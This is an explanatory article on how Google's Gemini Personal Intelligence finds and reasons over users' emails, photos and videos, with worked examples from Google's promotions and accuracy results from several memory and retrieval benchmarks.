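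### What each approach loses

Because Gemini selects data by searching, it can't use an item that the search misses, and it may not detect that anything is missing. The risk grows with the number of details a question needs. If each search had a 90% chance of finding the right item, independently of the others, Gemini would find all four details for the restaurant request only about 66% of the time. The loop reduces this risk because the model can try different words when a search returns nothing. It helps less when the search returns something plausible but wrong.

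Questions about a whole period are especially hard to answer by selecting a few items. Venkatachary acknowledges that someone who asks for a summary of last month's activities may get only a fraction of them. Such a summary draws on dozens of ordinary items, and a search that returns the top ten leaves out most of them.

Condensing an email loses detail. A summary such as "hotel in Lisbon, 12–15 March" is enough to choose a city, but Gemini needs the street address to choose a restaurant within walking distance. Writing a summary therefore requires guessing which details will matter later. Mistakes in the summary are also harder to spot, because the model no longer has the original email in its context. Gemini could avoid these problems by using summaries to decide which emails to retrieve in full.

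Loading everything avoids both problems, because nothing is discarded before the model receives the question. It suits a small collection, such as all the emails about one trip. A whole archive doesn't fit in current context windows, and processing it would be slow and expensive even if it did. It would also put every old booking into the context at once.

In Google's developer tools, Gemini can process a video in full or load only the parts of the transcript, pictures and sound that it needs for the question. According to Google's token guide, a one-hour lecture that takes about 1.08 million tokens in full might take only 108,000 this way. Google doesn't connect this method with Personal Intelligence, but the principle of loading only what is needed is the same. The reduction in tokens depends on the question, as it presumably does for a mailbox.

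The best approach is probably to combine a broad search for the right trip with a full reading of the few emails about it. Venkatachary's description suggests a similar mixture. He lists two strengths, retrieving specific details through tool calls and reasoning across many complex sources, and says Gemini often combines them.

### Why deletions can take days

Venkatachary writes that Gemini retrieves and reasons over personal data "in real-time", but Google warns that deletions and edits can take days to affect Gemini. Someone who corrects a date in a Drive document might still get the old one. This delay suggests that Gemini doesn't search the user's live mailbox for every question, because if it did, a deleted email would immediately stop affecting answers.

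Gemini most likely searches in real time but uses data that Google prepared earlier. Most search engines work this way, building an index, a stored structure that makes items quick to find, and consulting it when someone types a query. Dense retrieval especially needs an index because creating embeddings for 30,000 emails and photos while the user waited would take far too long. With those embeddings already stored, the system only has to convert the query to an embedding and compare it with them. If Google updates the index every few days, or removes deleted items in batches, Gemini could still find an email after the user has deleted it from Gmail.

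Google may also store conclusions drawn from the data. Its help page describes the Photos connection as including photos, videos and "insights derived from these". The page also says that personalization is based on insights about the user, their relationships and the people in their world. If Google had worked out from a set of photos that the user has a daughter, deleting one photo might not remove that conclusion until Google repeated the analysis.

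Both explanations could be true, but Google has confirmed neither. An outdated index could lead Gemini to quote an email that no longer exists. A stored insight could affect an answer even when there is no email or photo for the user to check. Since the warning is only that answers "may not be affected until days later", it could even be a precaution to cover delays that rarely occur.

Old chats can cause the same symptom. A detail that persists for weeks is more likely to come from a past chat than from a slow update.

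It's also unclear how quickly new information reaches Gemini. If a user changes hotels on the morning of a trip and Gemini doesn't find the new confirmation for days, the restaurant list will be useless. Google's warning covers only deleted and updated data, so new emails may well be available sooner.

### What else Google has not disclosed

Several other parts of the design remain unknown, and each would affect the answers people get:

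- How Gemini decides that a question is personal. A separate, faster program could sort questions before the main model sees them, or the model could decide for itself. A fast program would save time but might miss less obvious cases.
- How the engine compares results from different apps. An email, a photo and a past search are very different kinds of evidence, and a system that ranked them all on one scale could let a large photo library crowd out a single important email.
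- How many items each search returns, and how many rounds Gemini can run before it has to answer. Higher limits would find more but would also make answers slower and put more similar items into the context.
- How much of the context window Google reserves for personal data, and what it removes first when a long conversation fills the rest.
- Whether the engine condenses data in advance or only after the user asks a question. Summaries prepared in advance would be faster, but their author could not know what the question would be.
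- How often the engine finds the right items. Google lists missing information among the feature's known problems but gives no error rate for it.

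## How Gemini combines details in Google's car, travel and shopping examples

The reasoning that Google credits to Personal Intelligence covers both matching up records and drawing conclusions from them, and these fail for different reasons. Google's examples are easier to assess if they are broken into three kinds of step:

- A lookup finds a recorded fact, such as the license plate number in a photo of a van.
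- A join connects facts from different sources, such as the van's trim in an email and the tire size for that trim on a public website.
- An inference reaches a conclusion that no item states, such as that a family would enjoy an overnight train.

A lookup is wrong if Gemini picks the wrong item or misreads it. A join can be wrong even when both facts are right, because they may be about different things. For example, the email might describe a van that the family test-drove but didn't buy. An inference can be wrong even when Gemini has found the right items and correctly read and matched them.

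Google chose these examples to promote the feature, not to test it. Most are a sentence or two long and leave out the prompt and the full answer, so readers have to guess some of the steps between the data and the recommendation.

### Tires for the minivan

While in line at the tire shop, Woodward asked Gemini about tires for his family's van. Gemini suggested one option for daily driving and another for all-weather conditions, mentioning the family's road trips to Oklahoma, and gave ratings and prices for each. His second request, at the counter, concerned the van's plate number and trim, the version of the model he owned.

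| Detail | Source | Premise | Kind of step | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tire size | Public specifications | The specifications match this van | Join | The van has a different trim, or wheels that aren't standard |
| Ratings and prices | Public information | They apply to the suggested tires in the right size | Join | The price is old or for another size |
| All-weather option | Google Photos | The family takes road trips to Oklahoma | Inference | The family has stopped going, or takes another car |
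| Plate number | A picture in Google Photos | The plate in the picture is the van's current one | Lookup | The plate belongs to another car, or Gemini misreads a character |
| Trim | Gmail | An email about this van includes its trim | Lookup | The email is about another vehicle |

The plate number is the simplest of these, but Gemini still has to pick the right car, since a photo library may also include rental cars and neighbors' cars. It then has to read all seven characters correctly. If it read each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole plate right about 93% of the time. Woodward could check the result by looking at the photo.

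Tire size can depend on a car's trim, because different trims of one model can have different wheels. Woodward mentions the trim only after the plate number, so it's unclear whether Gemini had identified it when it recommended the tires. He also doesn't say whether he typed in the make and model. Venkatachary describes Gemini proactively finding tires for the user's specific car, which suggests that it could have found the make and model itself.

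Photos from Oklahoma are good evidence that the family went there, but to recommend the all-weather tires, Gemini also has to assume that they drove, that they took this van, that they will go again and that the weather on the way calls for a different tire. The times of the photos could help show whether they drove. For example, pictures taken in Amarillo at noon and in Oklahoma City, about 260 miles away, at four o'clock would fit a drive along the highway. Photos can't show whether the family will make the trip again.

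This inference is also the least risky part of the answer. Gemini offered the all-weather tires as one of two options, and Woodward knew how his family travels, so he could have chosen the other tires if Gemini had guessed wrong about Oklahoma. A wrong tire size would have been harder for him to notice because he didn't know the right one.

### What Gemini can infer from faces, places and times

The Oklahoma trips are an example of a broader use of Google Photos. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* explains that, depending on the user's settings, Google uses Photos data to infer the user's interests, their relationships to people in the pictures and where they have been. It does this partly by linking the user's face to where and when the pictures were taken.

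Suppose a photo from the afternoon of 4 July has a location in Tulsa, and Face Groups has matched a face in it to the group the user marked as their own. Together, the face, place and time show that the user was in Tulsa that afternoon. Repeating this across thousands of photos would produce something close to a travel diary.

The user's face matters because a photo library can include pictures from other people's lives. If the user saves a friend's vacation photos from Peru, the location alone would suggest that the user had been there. But relying on the face works less well for people who usually take the photos, since they appear in few of them. Google does not explain how it treats photos without the user's face.

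Photos and Gmail bookings are probably Gemini's best evidence of past trips. Google Maps Timeline can record more directly where a person's phone has been, but Google excludes it from the Maps data that users can connect to Gemini.

Inferring relationships requires more guesswork. If a man appears in photos with the same girl every summer for eight years, at the beach and at her birthday parties, she may well be his daughter, but the faces, dates and places might look much the same if she were a niece or a family friend. Venkatachary lists working out family relationships among the abilities that Gemini 3 improved.

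Users can replace some of these guesses with facts. In Google Photos, they can add a name and a relationship to each face group, and Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says these labels make answers from Ask Photos more accurate. The Gemini app can also search for pictures by saved relationship, so once someone has labeled a face as their daughter's, the app can look her up without having to infer who she is. Google doesn't say whether Personal Intelligence uses these labels when it infers relationships, but ignoring them would make little sense.

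Contacts, which users can now connect, could provide a further check because it can store birthdays. A contact whose birthday matches the date of a yearly party is probably the person with the cake.

All of this depends on Photos grouping faces correctly. Google's *Set up & manage your face groups* warns that its suggestions "aren't perfect". When Photos suggests merging two groups, the user can answer that the groups show the same person, answer that they show different people, or choose not sure. If a user mistakenly merged two sisters' groups, Gemini could treat their trips and hobbies as one person's and reach wrong conclusions, even if its reasoning was sound.

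### The spring break plan and other trips

Woodward gives much less detail about his family's spring break. He writes that Gemini analyzed the family's interests and past trips in Gmail and Photos, skipped the tourist traps, and suggested an overnight train journey and specific board games to play on the way.

Gemini could find past trips by looking up bookings in Gmail and pictures in Photos, then match each booking to the pictures from the same dates. This would be useful because a hotel confirmation has the name of a town, while the pictures might show that the family spent most of the week hiking.

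The train and the games are inferences, and Woodward doesn't mention which records led to them. Gemini could reasonably have inferred the train from photos of an earlier train ride, and the games from a receipt for a similar game. But an overnight train is a fairly common suggestion for a family vacation, so Gemini might have proposed it without any personal data. Woodward could have used "Try without personalization" to check whether the train still appeared. If it did, his emails and photos probably weren't the reason for it. One comparison wouldn't prove much, though, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

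Past trips are also ambiguous evidence of what a family wants next. Three beach vacations in a row might mean that the family loves the beach or that it is ready for something else, so Gemini could cite the same bookings to recommend another beach or to rule one out. Venkatachary describes planning spring break "based on places you've already been", which is compatible with both. An email complaining about the last beach would help, but few people write such things down.

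Facts about the family could make the plan a bad one. The grandparents may have chosen the earlier trips, or a child who liked trains at six may be bored by them at eleven. The plan also depends on public information, such as whether the train runs that week and has enough beds. If the family decided to fly instead, a board game chosen for a long evening in a sleeping compartment would be less useful.

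Google describes the evidence more clearly in an AI Mode example, in which someone wants activities the whole family would enjoy on a getaway. AI Mode finds the hotel booking in Gmail and suggests an interactive museum for the children. It also suggests an old-fashioned ice cream parlor because Google Photos contains many ice cream selfies. Finding the booking is a lookup, finding attractions near the hotel is a join, and concluding from the selfies that the family likes ice cream is an inference.

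The selfies are decent but skewed evidence. People photograph treats more often than ordinary lunches, so a photo library can make ice cream look like a bigger part of someone's diet than it is. Selfies are also mainly evidence of the preferences of the people in them. If the same two children are in every selfie, Gemini has little evidence of what their parents would enjoy.

Joins matter most in an example that Google published in March, about finding a meal during a layover. Gemini takes into account the arrival and departure gates, the walk between them, the time before boarding and the foods the person likes. Apart from the food, this is arithmetic:

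time to eat = boarding time − arrival time − walking time

If the traveler reaches the arrival gate at 12:10, boards at 13:20 and needs 20 minutes to walk, including the detour to the restaurant, 50 minutes are left. Gemini would need live flight information to keep these numbers current. Airlines often assign gates late and change them, so a confirmation email from two months ago is a poor source. If the first flight is 35 minutes late, only 15 minutes remain, and a sit-down restaurant is no longer a good recommendation, even if it suits the traveler's taste.

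### A coat for Chicago

Shopping questions usually involve a guess about taste, but Google's best-explained example also draws on a booked flight. When a person needs a new coat for an upcoming trip, AI Mode finds the flight confirmation in Gmail, works out that they are going to Chicago in March and suggests windproof, versatile coats from brands they prefer.

Gemini looks up the destination and the date. These would be wrong if the person had changed the trip or was only connecting through Chicago. O'Hare is a major connecting airport, so "Chicago" could appear in the itinerary of someone flying to Phoenix, who wouldn't need a coat suited to Chicago.

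AI Mode infers the likely weather by combining the flight with general knowledge about Chicago. March there is usually cold and windy, so it can recommend a windproof coat weeks ahead. It can't predict the actual weather that early, which is probably one reason to suggest something versatile.

Gemini infers the shopper's preferred brand. Google says on its Search help page that AI Mode might use past purchases in Gmail, or Photos data, to personalize its answer around hobbies, preferred brands and dining preferences. A receipt for a coat is strong evidence of the purchase but weaker evidence that the buyer likes the brand, since they may have bought the only coat on sale in their size, or bought it for someone else. Repeat purchases are more informative, because someone who wore one coat for three winters and then bought another from the same company probably prefers that brand.

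Google's other shopping examples rely on less evidence. In Google's AI Mode announcement, the writer was looking for sneakers, and AI Mode suggested a new style from a brand the writer had just bought. The writer bought the shoes immediately. A single recent purchase could also mean that a person already has enough shoes from that brand, but because the writer had asked for sneakers, it was more useful to take the purchase as a sign that the writer liked the brand.

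In the March example, someone wants a bag to match their new shoes. Gemini considers recent purchases and preferred brands, and includes bags with hardware, such as buckles and zippers, that goes with the shoes' gold color. The color could come straight from a receipt, but matching a bag's metal to the shoes is a common fashion rule that isn't specific to this user. Gemini applies that general rule to a personal fact, and the result would be wrong for someone who likes to mix metals.

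### When viewing and search history matter

In Venkatachary's restaurant example, Gemini can use past reservations, searches and YouTube history. One reservation at a ramen restaurant could lead Gemini to recommend ramen, and so could several ramen videos the user has watched, but the reservation is much better evidence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20% of users like ramen enough to want it on a trip. Of these users, 30% have a ramen reservation in their email and 30% have watched several ramen videos. Of the other users, only 3% have the reservation, perhaps because a friend chose the restaurant, but 15% have watched the videos.

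| Evidence | Ramen fans who have it | Other users who have it | Chance that a user with it is a fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past reservation | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| Several videos | 30% | 15% | 33% |

The chance for the reservation comes from dividing the fans who have one by everyone who has one:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 0.06 ÷ 0.084 ≈ 71%

The fans are equally likely to leave either record. The difference comes from the other users, who are more likely to watch a video, which is free and takes a few minutes, than to go to a dinner that costs money and takes an evening. In this example, a person who has watched the videos is still probably not a fan.

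Watching several videos on a topic isn't necessarily much stronger evidence of interest than watching one. YouTube recommends videos similar to those a person has already watched, so twenty ramen videos may all follow from one idle click. On a shared household account, someone else may have watched them. A reservation can also mislead, but unlike a recommended video, it requires a deliberate decision.

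Viewing history is a better source than receipts for some questions. If a user asks for a documentary to watch tonight, what they watched last month is direct evidence of their taste. Recent searches can also reveal a change before any purchase does. If someone with years of steakhouse receipts spends a week searching for vegetarian recipes, they may have stopped eating meat or may be expecting a vegetarian guest, so Gemini should ask.

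In Google's most speculative example, Gemini suggests poetry as a new hobby to someone because they enjoy reading and nature. A single record is unlikely to establish either interest, so Gemini would probably have to infer both, perhaps from book purchases and photos of forests, and then infer from them that the person might like poetry. These inferences seem easy to get wrong, which matters little if the user is only trying a poem but would make them a poor basis for booking a nonrefundable vacation.

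### The limit on sensitive inferences

Google sets one explicit limit on what Gemini should infer. Woodward and Venkatachary both write that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as the user's health, but will discuss this data if the user asks. So someone whose Gmail contains appointment reminders from a heart clinic should be able to ask for vacation ideas without getting a plan for a heart patient, and could still ask when the next appointment is.

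The limit applies to Gemini's behavior, but Gemini can still access sensitive records. Google warns that data from Connected Apps may relate to race, religion and health. Faces, places and times alone can reveal sensitive details. For example, a picture at the same church every Sunday suggests a religion, and a month of pictures in a hospital suggests an illness. Google gives health as an example of a sensitive subject but doesn't list the others the limit covers. It is also unclear whether Gemini avoids making these inferences or makes them without mentioning them.

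The limit is hard to define for recommendations. If all of a user's past reservations are at halal restaurants, the most helpful suggestion would probably be more halal restaurants. Gemini could suggest them without ever stating that the user is Muslim, but it would be relying on a pattern closely tied to religion. Ruling this out would make the recommendations worse, while allowing it would let Gemini act on a sensitive inference as long as it doesn't state it.

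Gemini's caution about health information can also make its suggestions worse. Suppose the family in the ice cream example has an email from a school nurse about a child's new milk allergy. A human travel agent who had read it would leave out the ice cream parlor, or at least check the menu. Gemini might have to ignore the email because nobody asked about health. Parents can avoid the problem by mentioning the allergy in their request.

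Gemini can use what users tell it directly more freely. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), if Memory (the setting for using past chats) is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a person's chats to personalize its answers. This is consistent with the limit, since Gemini doesn't have to assume what the user has already stated. Users may still be surprised if a meal plan reflects a diagnosis they asked about two months earlier.

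### What a cited source can confirm

Woodward promises that users won't have to guess where an answer comes from, but Google commits only to having Gemini try to show its sources. AI Mode makes the process more visible. According to 9to5Google's *AI Mode rolling out Personal Intelligence to make Google Search ‘uniquely yours’*, it displays "Checking Connected Apps" and "Applying Personal Intelligence" as it works and marks its citations with Gmail and Google Photos icons. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personal Intelligence Small App Icons In Responses* (2026) shows these icons beside individual parts of an answer, so a user can tell which recommendation drew on which app. PPC Land's *Google's AI now shows which of your apps it reads* reports that the search consultant Glenn Gabe found that tapping an icon in AI Mode brings up citations that lead to the underlying information or photos.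 It also describes the icons in the Gemini app.

Such a link is almost enough to check a lookup, because a user who doubts the plate number can open the photo and read the plate. A join takes more work to check, because the user has to open both sources and make sure they match. In the coat example, the flight confirmation would show whether Chicago is the destination or a connection, but the user would have to check the weather separately.

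An inference can be wrong even when its source is genuine. Suppose AI Mode recommends a coat "because you prefer this brand" and adds a Gmail icon that opens a real receipt. The receipt confirms that the user bought something from the brand, but not that they prefer it. The citation may even make the claim look better supported than it is, since people are used to treating a source as proof of the sentence beside it.

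A citation also doesn't show what Gemini left out. The user may have bought one coat from this brand and five from others, but a link to the one receipt doesn't show the other purchases. A better explanation would include the number of purchases behind the claim, so that the user could see whether it was based on a habit or a single purchase.

Users can ask Gemini why it thinks they prefer the brand, which is useful if the answer leads to records they can open. But the model also writes this explanation, and Google warns in its privacy notice that such models can present inaccurate information as factual. The reason Gemini gives may be plausible but may not be what produced the recommendation.

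Google is planning a display that might help with this. Newsroom America reported that in November Google announced a "Personalization" icon for AI Mode, which will appear below tailored answers and show the context AI Mode used. Users will be able to correct that context by replying, for example, "I'm no longer a vegetarian." The example suggests that the display may include conclusions about the user as well as the emails and photos behind them. If so, a person could reject a mistaken conclusion without working out which old receipt it came from.

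## How accurately AI systems answer questions across emails, photos and videos

Google's launch paper lists the kinds of mistakes Personal Intelligence makes but gives no accuracy figures. Woodward writes that Google tested the beta extensively and that some mistakes remain, but does not say how common they are.

Outside researchers have measured similar systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The benchmarks below help separate retrieval errors, where the search misses an item the answer depends on, from reasoning errors, where the model has the right items but gets the wrong answer from them. They don't cover Google's Personal Intelligence engine, so they can't give its error rate.

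### ATM-Bench

The closest match to Personal Intelligence is ATM-Bench, a benchmark that Mei and colleagues released in March 2026. They built it on their four-year archive of 6,741 emails, 3,759 images and 533 videos. Of its 1,038 questions, 1,013 are in the main set and require an average of 1.6 items from the archive, while the 25 in the hard set require an average of 6.3. The oldest and newest items needed for a hard question are 226 days apart on average, so a search limited to recent emails would often miss some of them.

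The researchers first had AI models write the questions, but they produced questions few people would ask, such as how many days passed between a booking and the stay. People more often remember one detail and want the rest, such as when and where they photographed a deer. Five human annotators therefore wrote the questions, which took about 200 hours, and a second annotator checked each one.

The scoring depends on the type of answer:

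- For a number, such as a date or a price, the answer has to match exactly. It scores 1 or 0.
- For a list, the score is the number of items that appear in both the system's list and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list has four photos and the system returns three of them plus a wrong one, it scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.
- For an open-ended answer, a separate language model compares it with the correct one and gives it 1 or 0.

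The results below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

To protect privacy, the researchers blurred faces, discarded pictures that an AI model flagged as sensitive, such as photos of IDs, and had a language model rewrite each email in a few sentences. ATM-Bench therefore can't test how well a system recognizes family members, and it probably includes few lookups like Woodward's license plate. The short, tidy emails may also make the benchmark easier than working with a real mailbox.

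### A hotel bill with two versions

One question is how much the user paid for their hotel on a recent trip to Portugal. To answer it, a system has to identify the trip, notice that there were two hotel stays, find the final price of each and add them up. A reservation email and a later invoice give different prices, and the invoice is correct. The total is €842.97.

Mei and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the relevant items, including the invoice. The model answered €853.26, the sum of €408 and €445.26, because it used the earlier booking confirmation. The answer was about 1% too high, but it scored zero.

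This was a reasoning error. A retrieval error could have produced the same answer if the search had returned the booking confirmation but not the invoice. The user couldn't tell from the answer which error had occurred, but the two need different fixes. A better search would find a missing invoice, but it wouldn't help a model that has the invoice and uses the wrong price.

GPT-5 made a similar mistake about a dinner in Sligo, Ireland. Two photos taken minutes apart were labeled with different restaurants because faulty location data had placed one at a kebab shop. GPT-5 named the kebab shop, although the user remembered eating beef and fish and the other photo had the correct name, Café Bohème. Gemini could face the same problem, since Google Photos estimates locations for some pictures.

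In *Multimodal Memory Puzzles*, Mei, Chen and colleagues describe a question that requires combining information from an email and photos. The user asks what they ordered at a restaurant called Fancett. The restaurant's name appears only in a confirmation email and the dishes only in photos, so a system has to work out the time of the visit from the email and then look for photos from that time.

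A follow-up question is which wine the user ordered that night. The records don't include this, so the correct response is to say so. But only about 0.3% of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, so a high overall score wouldn't be good evidence that a system avoids inventing answers.

### Finding the evidence and using it

Mei and colleagues compared a standard search-and-answer system with several memory systems, which store personal records and search them for a language model. The best score in this comparison was 51.0 on the main set and 17.6 on the hard set. The standard system scored the 51.0, and it reached 55.8 with a different search model and a second model to re-rank the results.

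These scores come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small answering model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that the leading models of the time would have scored under 20 on the hard set.

In a second test, the researchers skipped the search and gave each model exactly the items it needed. On the hard set, GPT-5 scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.3. That set has only 25 questions, so the gap amounts to fewer than three of them. Both models did better on the main set, where GPT-5 scored 85.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.6.

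Qwen3-VL-8B was used in both tests, so its scores give a fairer measure of the harm done by poor searches. Comparing GPT-5's 74.7 with the 17.6 would exaggerate that harm, because the answering model also changed. The table uses the standard system with its original search model.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the system had to find the evidence | 51.0 | 16.3 |
| Score with the right evidence supplied | 77.8 | 47.3 |
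| Points gained by supplying the evidence | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| Points still missing | 22.2 | 52.7 |

On the main set, failing to find the evidence and failing to use it caused losses of similar size. On the hard set, the first ten search results included only 38% of the needed items, but better retrieval alone would not have been enough, because the model still lost more than half of the available points when it had every needed item.

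The split is approximate, because supplying only the right items also removes irrelevant ones. In *ATM-Bench*, Mei (2026) tests how much this matters by giving the same small model all the items it needs, mixed with realistic but irrelevant items from the archive.

| Items given to Qwen3-VL-8B | Average tokens | Hard-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the needed items | 5,700 | 40.1 |
| 25 items, including all the needed ones | 15,900 | 25.4 |
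| 50 items, including all the needed ones | 29,000 | 24.9 |
| 100 items, including all the needed ones | 56,000 | 10.9 |

The score fell by almost three quarters even though no information was missing. A longer list of search results is more likely to contain the invoice, but it also makes a small model less likely to use it. A larger model such as Gemini would probably do better, since 56,000 tokens is a small part of its context window. These scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the original paper, which differ even for similar tests.

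### Structured records and dates

The original paper also compares two ways of recording the same information. One is a plain description, such as "On Jan 1st, 2020 afternoon, I was at Scotiabank Arena, watching ice hockey." The other is a structured record with separate fields for the time, the place, the things in the picture and any visible text.

When the model was given the right evidence, structured records raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 70.0 to 77.8 on the main set and from 25.6 to 47.3 on the hard set. They also raised the share of needed items that the standard system's search found in its first ten results, from 62% to 69%. A likely reason is that a program can match or compare dates more easily when each one is in its own field.

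This matters for context packing because emails and many photos already come with a date, and some photos have a location. If Google condenses them into prose, Gemini may lose some of this advantage. A summary that keeps the date and location fields could be short and easy to use. Google hasn't disclosed which format it uses.

A dense retrieval model that searched the pictures directly found only 40% of the needed items, while models that searched the written records found 69% to 75%. Mei and colleagues suggest that the model gave too little weight to dates and places because there was so much image data. They tested only one such model, with 2 billion parameters, so Google's newer Gemini Embedding 2 may not have this problem.

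An earlier benchmark supports the use of dates and places. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-QA*, studied questions about pictures that people take with wearable devices such as smart glasses. A user might say "remember where I parked" and ask about it later. Their system, Pensieve, ranks each picture by adding up four scores:

total = w₁ × date match + w₂ × recency + w₃ × place match + w₄ × similarity

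The weights, w₁ to w₄, come from training on example questions. Similarity is the usual dense retrieval score. The date match is 1 if the picture falls within the period that the question mentions, such as last week, and 0 otherwise. The recency score counts only when the question calls for a recent picture. For a picture taken d days ago, it is:

recency = (e^(−d/3) + e^(−d/90) + e^(−d/365)) ÷ 3

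This gives about 0.90 for yesterday, 0.55 for 30 days ago and 0.13 for a year ago. If someone asked the assistant to remember a parking space on all three dates, the pictures may look almost the same, but yesterday's gets the highest score. A similar method could help Gemini avoid answering with last year's hotel booking, if it used the check-in date.

On the larger of the benchmark's two test sets, GPT-4o answered 49.2% of the questions correctly with an ordinary image search and 71.1% with Pensieve. Pensieve also adds written descriptions and any text visible in the pictures, so dates and places account for only part of the gain. Llama 3.3, a text-only model, reached 70.3% using the written records alone, so good notes about a picture were almost as useful as the picture for these questions.

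### Later scores on ATM-Bench

Systems have improved since the first ATM-Bench results. Later in March, Mei published scores for coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a model can search files, read the results and search again. In October, *MemSteer* (Huang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reported scores for a specialized memory system.

| System | Answering model | Main set | Hard set |
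|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores in the original paper when the system had to search | Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | not reported | 33.8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | not reported | 39.7 |
| MemSteer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 29.1 |

Codex scored more than twice as high on the hard set as the best of the original systems, but it used about 15.5 million tokens, or roughly half a million per question. Claude Code used about a third as many. Using half a million tokens per question would be slow and expensive for an assistant that people expect to answer within seconds. The hard set is too small to rank the two agents, since their scores differ by the equivalent of less than two questions.

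MemSteer generates practice questions from a user's own records and uses the mistakes to improve how the system stores, searches and presents those records, without changing the answering model. This improved on a basic keyword search by 13.4 points on the main set, from a baseline of 54.9, and by 20.9 points on the hard set, from a baseline of 8.2. The practice questions came from the same archive as the test questions, so a system without this practice on a user's archive might do worse.

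With the right evidence supplied, DeepSeek-V4 scores 71.8 on the main set, only 3.5 points above MemSteer's result, so most of the remaining errors on ordinary questions now come from the answering step. On the hard set, which by then had 31 questions, supplying the evidence raises the score from 29.1 to 46.2, so systems still lose many points both in finding the evidence and in answering from it.

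Some evidence is hard to find because it doesn't resemble the question. *GraphMemix* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of ATM-Bench's evidence an initial search could reach. About 68% of the needed items were in the first ten results. Another 15% could be reached by going from the items found to related ones, such as records from the same place. The last 16% could not be reached either way. Gemini's repeated searches could recover some items in a similar way.

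These results don't include Gemini 4 or the other leading models of late 2026. Those models may well make fewer reasoning errors, and better agents may find more of the evidence, so the scores don't measure what the best systems can do today.

### Searching across apps

ATM-Bench puts all its records in one archive, but Gemini also has to decide which apps to search. *SPIEval* (Ye, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this problem in August. Its 250 tasks involve a fictional phone user with 4,335 records in ten simulated apps. The records are text, with no photos or videos.

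For example, to carry out the request "Call my manager," the model has to identify the manager from meeting records, find the number in the contacts app and learn from a note that the user prefers video calls. On average, the records relevant to a task are spread across about six apps.

The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 57.3% of the tasks, and the weakest completed 16.4%. The researchers attribute 79% of the failures to finding the wrong information. Models often accepted a plausible record instead of searching further to check it. For example, a model might stop after finding a person's old phone number when a newer one was also on file.

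Gemini also chooses when to stop searching, so it could settle for last year's hotel booking in the same way.

Ye and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult, with scattered clues and very short instructions, so 57.3% is not an estimate of success on everyday requests. Many people ask Gemini questions that can be answered from just one receipt or appointment.

### Facts that appear only in pictures

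ATM-Bench mostly asks about events, prices and places. Personal Intelligence also infers lasting facts about people, such as their interests and relationships, from their photos. *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of inference. In one example, a kitchen photo shows a cat bowl and a scratching post while the conversation is about something else. The system should later be able to answer that the user has a cat.

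The benchmark has 696 multiple-choice questions about ten invented users, with 1,718 AI-generated images. All the systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between them come from what each one stored and retrieved.

| What Gemini 3.1 Pro received | Tokens | Facts visible only in pictures | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant evidence | 1,900 | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| The user's whole history | 325,000 | 91.4% | 95.1% |
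| Records from VisualMem, the researchers' system | 1,980 | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Records from MemOS, an existing memory system | 1,187 | 52.1% | 56.0% |

Gemini made few reasoning errors when it had the relevant pictures. Most of the lost accuracy came from the memory systems, which discarded or failed to retrieve details that were needed later. For example, the caption "a tidy kitchen" can be accurate but omit a cat bowl that is needed to answer a later question.

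Giving Gemini the whole history worked better than using either memory system, but it used more than 160 times as many tokens as VisualMem. Many real photo libraries also wouldn't fit in the context window.

VisualMem's way of handling ambiguous photos could also help Personal Intelligence. If it's unclear whose home a photo shows, the system sets the photo aside until later pictures or conversations provide more evidence. A system that decides immediately may mistake a friend's kitchen or cat for the user's. In a version of VisualMem that used less of each conversation, removing the step that sets photos aside reduced accuracy on questions about recurring people from 95% to 60%.

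The high scores probably overstate how well Gemini would do with real photos. The model chose from a list of possible answers, and the researchers generated the pictures to be consistent and checked them by hand. Real libraries have blurry photos, screenshots and pictures from other people. Still, these scores are more direct evidence about Gemini than ATM-Bench's scores for small models, because they come from a model of the same generation as the one Personal Intelligence launched with.

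### Hands-on tests of Personal Intelligence

Hands-on tests cover the actual product, including Google's retrieval engine, but involve very few questions. In April 2026, an angel investor described a three-round test on a personal account in Tremendous' *I Tested Google's New Personal Intelligence* (2026). The first task, which seemed easy, was to find the flight number for a trip to Tokyo later that month.

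Gemini said the investor was flying Japan Airlines to Narita, but the flight was on United to Haneda, Tokyo's other main airport. The investor gave this round an F, though the post's title calls the feature great for digging through email.

This was a simple lookup, so the error is more worrying than a poor restaurant suggestion. Someone who trusted the answer could have gone to the wrong terminal. The cause is unclear from the answer alone. Gemini may have found an email about a different flight, which would be a retrieval error, or it may have had the United confirmation and still given the wrong details. It may also have found nothing and guessed, since Japan Airlines and Narita are both plausible for a trip to Tokyo.

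One failure is little evidence of how often Gemini gets flights wrong. If it answered 90% of such questions correctly, one tester in ten would still get a wrong answer to their first question, and might be more likely than the other nine to write about it. Google's promotional examples are biased toward successes. Gemini could have found Woodward's license plate correctly and gotten the investor's flight wrong at a wide range of error rates.

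A more informative test would need many questions with known answers. With 100 independent questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy would usually be within about six percentage points of that. Even then, the result would apply mainly to questions about that person's data. Gemini would have a harder task with a frequent flyer who has dozens of similar bookings than with someone who takes one trip a year. The investor's test also took place in April, and Google has since released newer models.

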